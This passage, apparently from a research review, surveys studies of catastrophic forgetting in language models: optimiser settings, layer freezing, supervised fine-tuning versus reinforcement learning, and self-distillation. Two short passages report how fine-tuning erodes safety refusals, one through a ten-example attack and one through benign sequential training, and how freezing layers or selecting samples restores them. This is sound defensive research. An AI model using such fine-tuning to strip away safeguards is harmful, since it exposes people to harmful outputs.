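A lower loss need not mean better answers, so Pythia-6.9B was also tested on five standard benchmarks after training on mathematics with 1 per cent replay. Average accuracy fell by 3.2 points with the usual $\epsilon$ and by 0.5 points with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ for the output layer. In another test, with Qwen and Korean text, 1 per cent replay alone removed 28 per cent of the forgetting, the larger $\epsilon$ alone removed 70 per cent, and both together removed 80 per cent.

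LoRA normally leaves the output layer frozen, which helps limit forgetting. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen on Korean with LoRA at a high learning rate, training the output layer as well raised forgetting from 0.12 to 2.82 nats, and using the larger $\epsilon$ reduced it to 0.25. But freezing the output layer is not enough by itself. When they trained the whole body of TinyLlama at the same high rate with its output layer frozen, forgetting was 5.13 nats, compared with 0.06 with LoRA.

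Replacing Adam entirely may do more harm than good. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared optimisers at equal performance on the new task. Models pretrained with AdamW, the usual version of Adam, forgot least when fine-tuned with AdamW and significantly more when fine-tuned with plain gradient descent. Models pretrained with Muon, a newer optimiser, forgot least with Muon. Liu and colleagues think an optimiser shapes a model's activations during pretraining, and that later updates do less damage if they suit those activations. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also reports that in models pretrained with AdamW, Muon-based methods caused 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as AdamW at equal loss on the new text. Adam can therefore suit most of a model and still move the output vectors of missing tokens too far.

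### When new text uses the old vocabulary

If missing tokens cause forgetting, counting them before training should show which new texts will cause the most. Han and colleagues measure vocabulary deficiency, the share of positions in old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For the Pythia models, it was 34 per cent when the new text was mathematics, 56 per cent for code and 63 per cent for Korean. Forgetting in Pythia-410M increased in the same order, from 0.043 nats for mathematics to 0.080 for code and 0.657 for Korean.

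The steep rise for Korean is partly due to a higher learning rate, which by the paper's estimate roughly quadrupled the forgetting. Vocabulary deficiency also correctly ranked the amounts of forgetting within two other models, but it predicted the amount poorly across different models.

A cleaner comparison uses two sets of instructions and answers in the same format, Alpaca in English and KoAlpaca in Korean. Only the Korean set leaves much of the old vocabulary unused.

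| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting removed by larger output ε, English | 14.6% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Forgetting removed by larger output ε, Korean | 29.8% | 33.1% | 43.3% |

With English instructions, most of the forgetting came from the body. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, reduced forgetting by 28 to 45 per cent, but it also reduced learning by 4 to 15 per cent. Raising $\epsilon$ for the whole body reduced forgetting by 35.6 per cent in Qwen with almost no loss of learning. In Pythia-1.4B, it reduced forgetting by 32.5 per cent and learning by 6.7 per cent. Body weights are used for both old and new text, so slowing their updates can also slow learning, whereas a missing token's output vector has nothing to learn from the new text.

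### Repairs after training

The missing tokens' vectors drift together, so subtracting their shared movement after training might seem an easy repair. In three models trained on Korean, a single direction accounted for 66 to 81 per cent of the vectors' movement, compared with 3 to 13 per cent for common tokens. Hidekel and Raviv found a similar concentration in the model's outputs, but Han and colleagues do not establish that the two are connected.

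Removing part of this shared movement reversed at most 4.6 per cent of the forgetting. Removing all of it reversed no more and reduced what the models had learned by 8 to 134 per cent, which left one model worse at Korean than before training. Removing everything except the shared movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as severe. Han and colleagues conclude that the remaining changes compensate for the shared movement, so removing either one alone does damage. It is unclear why training without old text would produce changes that protect performance on that text.

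Palit and colleagues had more success removing one direction from each matrix, but they edited the layers inside the transformer and measured recall of facts. Han and colleagues also had better results with a less selective edit. In a run with 1 per cent replay, moving every weight in Qwen halfway back to its pretrained value undid 81 per cent of the forgetting, but also about 30 per cent of the learning.

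### Attention, feed-forward layers and lower layers

Other studies place forgetting in different parts of the network. An early one, *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Gu and Feng, 2020), agrees with Han and colleagues. Gu and Feng trained translation models on general text, mostly news, and then on specialised text such as laws. They froze one part of the model at a time. Freezing the output layer reduced forgetting most without harming the new translations, but they did not identify which tokens were responsible.

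In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) froze the output layer and still found severe forgetting. They taught five skills in turn, including counting and telling the time, to models that read both images and text, and tested the models on eight general benchmarks.

| Language-model layers trained | Gain on new skills | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
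| All | 31.8 points | 23.3 points |
| Attention only | 24.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Feed-forward, except the last matrix of each layer | 30.5 points | 2.1 points |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text. The last matrix of a feed-forward layer writes the layer's result into the representation. After the model was trained on counting with its feed-forward layers free to change, it gave number tokens a higher probability even when describing pictures, and its general performance fell as this bias grew. A model can therefore come to favour the new answers because its representations shift, even when every output vector stays fixed.

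Results from training only the attention layers need careful interpretation, since the model may forget little simply because it learns little. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of factual questions it could already answer and ones it could not. They then tested it on other factual questions it could answer before the training.

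| Layers trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only attention protected old facts, but leaving the new facts out of training also protected them. This objection applies less to the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, whose models gained nearly 25 points on new skills when only attention was trained. Learning a skill may require different changes to a model than storing a fact does.

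Kaplan and colleagues also varied the names in the new facts. When the names resembled real ones, forgetting rose sharply with the number of facts. When the names were random strings, even a million new facts caused almost none. As the kernel formula suggests, old answers change most when the model represents old and new inputs similarly. A count of missing tokens does not measure this similarity.

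Zheng and colleagues link the forgetting to the lowest layers. They compared the directions the weights moved at different stages of training. The first 150 steps on new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question-answering stage, apparently undoing that stage's changes. Later steps moved the lowest layers in almost unrelated directions. Freezing the six lowest layers of Llama 2 also largely preserved its refusals after the ten-example attack described earlier, reducing its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 99.8 to 1.2 per cent.

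Freezing layers did poorly when the model had more to learn. In a test of adding facts to Llama 3, freezing six layers reduced success from 62.5 to 51.5 per cent. When Han and colleagues froze the six lowest layers of Qwen during training on Korean, forgetting rose by 2.5 per cent and learning fell by 11.4 per cent. Zheng and colleagues used biographies in which both groups of people had the same kinds of facts, so probably few answer tokens were missing from the new text, which would make the output vectors less likely to drift.

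### Why tracking and freezing can disagree

Some researchers locate forgetting by measuring which weights or activations change most. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) locates it this way in early attention layers and in feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. The paper is weak evidence because it also reports fine-tuning closed models such as Claude Fable 5, whose weights are not public.

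As in the two-weight model, how far weights move is a poor guide to the harm done. Adam makes distance even less informative because it gives weights with very different gradients similar steps. In Pythia-410M, the group of weights with the largest gradients moved only 1.4 times as far as the group with the smallest, although its gradients were at least 100 times as large.

Freezing tests whether a change was necessary for the forgetting, but the shares it assigns to different changes need not add up to 100 per cent. In the earlier fox example, preventing either the fall in the cat logit or the rise in the fox logit would have prevented the whole error, so the two shares would total 200 per cent. Freezing a lower layer also changes the input to every later layer, and therefore how the output vectors move.

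Freezing weights can also block useful adjustments. When Pythia-410M was trained on Korean instructions, freezing its entire output layer increased forgetting by 3.7 per cent, while slowing updates only to the weights with small gradients reduced it by 29.8 per cent. Han and colleagues think the common tokens' vectors had been compensating for changes elsewhere in the model.

In the same experiment, freezing attention removed 42.7 per cent of the forgetting with almost no loss of learning, more than the larger $\epsilon$ did. In Pythia-1.4B, freezing attention removed 30.2 per cent and the larger $\epsilon$ removed 33.1 per cent. The attention freeze covered many more weights, and Han and colleagues did not repeat it with groups of equal size. They leave open whether attention causes a separate share of the forgetting.

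## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually adapt a language model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it with softmax cross-entropy on answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning is on-policy when the answers come from the current version of the model.

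Both methods act on the log-probability of an answer. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The advantage $A$ measures how good an answer is, usually compared with the model's other answers to the same question. If $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, reinforcement learning is cross-entropy on the model's own correct answers. So if the two methods cause different amounts of forgetting, the form of the loss isn't necessarily the reason.

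### Forgetting at similar gains

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each question and scores each against the group's average. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy across the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

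The table shows the points gained on the new task, with the points lost elsewhere in brackets. A negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 (27.8) | 18.4 (3.4) | 24.2 (5.6) | 17.0 (0.2) |
| General knowledge | 11.1 (38.5) | 14.6 (−0.2) | 9.4 (14.6) | 8.4 (0.2) |
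| Countdown | 25.5 (36.4) | 60.4 (−0.5) | 10.4 (29.2) | 29.2 (−0.3) |

The fairest comparison is Qwen on general knowledge, where the two methods' gains were within a point of each other. Supervised fine-tuning lost 14.6 points there, while reinforcement learning lost 0.2. On instructions, supervised fine-tuning also learned more than reinforcement learning, which may explain some of its extra forgetting.

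Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, controlled for this by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method reached between new and earlier tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on earlier tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning of larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, produced the same trade-off in chemistry.

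### Two ways to be right

A new task often has many good solutions, and some lie much further from the original model than others. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Two training runs each raise the model's accuracy from 70 to 98 per cent.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
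| First final model | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Second final model | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.63 |

The divergence of the second model is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.02} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.96} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.02} \approx 2.63$$

Most of this comes from A, a correct answer that the model has almost stopped producing. The first model keeps the original six-to-one ratio of A to B, and no other model with 98 per cent accuracy is closer to the original.

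Cross-entropy can lead to either model, depending on the training answers. If the training answer is always B, the gradients $p_k - y_k$ for the logits of A, B and C are 0.6, −0.9 and 0.3. The first step lowers A's logit twice as much as C's, although A is correct. If the training data are the model's own answers with the wrong ones removed, six in seven are A and one in seven is B. The gradients are then −0.26, −0.04 and 0.3, so the step raises the logits of both correct answers and lowers only C's.

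On-policy reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 works like the second case, except that the model keeps generating new answers as it changes. The probability of A gradually rises relative to that of B, because the model gives A more often and so receives more reward for it. But even a final model with probabilities of 0.96 for A and 0.02 for B would have a divergence of only 0.69.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, this kind of training converges to the fully correct model nearest the original, as measured by KL divergence in the opposite direction. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a simple geometry, which is generally not true of neural networks, so it supports the explanation but does not guarantee it.

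### Predicting forgetting from the new task

For a converged network, KL divergence on the old data equals forgetting, but a language model has too many old abilities to check in this way. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore measured the divergence on the new task's questions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\bigr]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. To test this measure, they used a problem small enough for hundreds of training runs. A three-layer network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, with 500 images for each task. It then trained only on the digits, and the researchers measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so there were many perfect solutions.

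In one supervised version, every even image had the label 0 and every odd image the label 1. In another, each even image was randomly labelled 0 or 4, and each odd image 1 or 5. These versions had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, both followed the same curve as reinforcement learning. The curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on how it was measured, and changes in activations for 52 to 55 per cent.

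These results count against a simpler explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025). The paper reports that supervised fine-tuning changes weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and suggests that reinforcement learning might cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning if it changed the weights more.

In language models, the KL curve accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, tasks and methods, so a straight line would account for only about 27 per cent. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on general knowledge, using its own earlier answers led to a smaller divergence than using another model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but to more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). Training the same model on Countdown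 with GRPO produced a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting. These estimates used only 100 examples each, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. The same divergence evidently causes more forgetting on some tasks than on others.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that the new task is the wrong place to measure. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

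$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002, the average reward can change by at most 0.1. The divergence on new questions gives no such guarantee unless the new questions resemble the old ones. The bound is also loose for long answers. At 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.002 it reaches 1, which rules nothing out.

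### The loss or the source of the answers

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. The model trains on its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones, because a below-average answer has a negative advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
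|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers from another source | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |
| The model's own current answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

SimPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, while 1–0 REINFORCE caused about as little as GRPO. The source of the answers therefore mattered much more than whether the model learned from wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning and 1–0 REINFORCE both use cross-entropy on correct answers, yet they caused different amounts of forgetting. This is strong evidence that cross-entropy itself was not responsible for the difference.

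Chen and colleagues tested two other features of reinforcement learning. GRPO often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, but removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. Plain REINFORCE, which does not compare answers within a group, also caused little forgetting. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, REINFORCE raised its score by 11.9 points with no loss elsewhere, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised it by 10.4 points with a loss of 29.2 elsewhere. This counts against a 2025 proposal by Lai and colleagues that the way methods like GRPO calculate the advantage protects old abilities.

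Supervised training on fixed answers can work well if the answers lead to a solution close to the original network. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from that network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network that had already finished reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting.

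One result from Chen and colleagues is harder to explain. They had the original model answer each training question five times, kept the correct answers and trained the model on them with cross-entropy. As in the example with A and B, these answers should lead to a nearby solution. But Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on general knowledge, compared with 0.3 with GRPO, and its divergence from the original model was nearly ten times as large as with GRPO. This may be because a few fixed answers per question poorly represent the range of answers the model might give. Training with cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of those particular answers, even though the original model would often have worded them differently.

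Forgetting fell to little or none when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the questions, and its accuracy on the new task was about the same or higher. Writing new answers once per pass takes less compute than writing them at every step.

### Which way the divergence runs

In theory, one might expect supervised fine-tuning to cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model, supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalises a model for missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which allows the model to cover one part of the target and miss the rest.

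Chen and colleagues examined this with a simulation in which one peak of a probability curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model itself had only one peak, supervised training did forget slightly less than reinforcement learning. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, supervised training had lost 0.64 in overlap with the old one, and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70.

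The result was reversed when the model started with two peaks. Reinforcement learning moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one almost untouched, while supervised training took probability from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The two-peak case is probably more realistic, because a language model can already do many different things. But when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

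*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, but gives the two methods different targets. The reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour, while the supervised data contain only new behaviour, so the best supervised fit gives the old behaviour no weight. If a share $\lambda$ of the supervised data comes from replay, the best supervised fit keeps exactly that share of old behaviour. Some of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning in this theory therefore comes from including the old behaviour in its target.

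### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, but developers often have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training by using one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question together with an example answer $c$, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer $y$, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the teacher's:

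$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If the teacher and the student's text are held fixed, this loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as targets. Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but this direction worked best in practice.

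The teacher is useful because an example changes its answers while keeping them close to what the model would normally write. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42 per cent of problems without examples and all of them with examples. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost much of each skill once training on the next began. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers gave lower accuracy on tool use than training on the student's own text, so a good teacher alone was not enough to reach the higher accuracy.

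Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It also did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from the examples in its prompt. It struggled to teach a model to write out its reasoning if the model did not already do so, because that requires a large change in how the model answers.

### Gentler supervised training

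Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that this makes supervised fine-tuning look worse than it needs to. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with many learning rates and batch sizes, and chose the settings with the highest score for points gained on the new task minus points lost elsewhere. The table shows the gains, with the losses in brackets.

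| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 (1.4) | 37.0 (3.2) |
| Tool use | 28.5 (2.7) | 28.5 (2.1) |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 (9.9) | 26.7 (5.4) |

Choosing by chemistry accuracy alone would have increased the gain from supervised fine-tuning by 2.2 points and the loss elsewhere by 7.1 points. Joshi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment on general knowledge, in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting. When they used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere.

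Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their models failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Batch size may explain part of this disagreement. Joshi and colleagues found that at low learning rates, smaller batches, which allow more steps in each pass, usually matched or improved the gain without adding to the forgetting.

Self-distillation still did better on the bar exam questions. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points elsewhere, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, although it too caused forgetting when the settings were badly chosen.

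Scores fell mostly on tests that require the model to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem, and were comparatively stable on multiple-choice tests. Some of the lost ability may therefore still be stored but hard to use, though Joshi and colleagues did not check this by testing the same knowledge in both formats.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had underestimated forgetting under reinforcement learning because they used old datasets, which the models might have seen in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and puzzles. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks, measured right after training on each one and again after the last task.

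| Method | Right after each task | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

GSPO is a newer relative of GRPO. Models trained with either method forgot substantially, though less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty, measured on the current task's questions, improved the final result here, but not consistently in the smaller and larger models that Luo and colleagues tried, and it reduced learning on new tasks. Their method, CPO, marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalises moving them again. Like elastic weight consolidation, it protects particular weights, but it needs no extra gradient calculations to choose them. Protecting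 the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

How much a model forgets during reinforcement learning also varies widely by task. In *CFA* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned navigation to 93.4 per cent accuracy, and its worst loss on any other benchmark was about 1 to 2 points. After the same model learned medical questions or puzzles, its worst losses were 25.0 to 38.9 points. Model size alone did not predict forgetting, because both a smaller and a larger model forgot much more than this one when they learned navigation.

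A model can even forget within a single task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test questions during reinforcement learning and reports that models lose the ability to answer some of them as training continues. Replaying successful answers helped the models remain able to solve a wider range of questions.

### Forgotten refusals

Models can also forget safety training during ordinary fine-tuning. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmless data for general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension in turn. Before this training, 2.1 per cent of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded with Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.2 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the four stages, the rates rose to 36.7 and 44.2 per cent, and the rate for the third model,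 Qwen3 4B, was 16.6 per cent. A KL penalty hardly helped, with rates of 33.5, 43.6 and 17.8 per cent. Keeping only training examples with moderate gradients reduced the rates to 10.2, 18.3 and 6.0 per cent, considerably lower than with a random selection. The examples with the largest gradients tended to have very short answers, while these models normally write longer ones, so here too the most harmful training answers were those least like the model's own.
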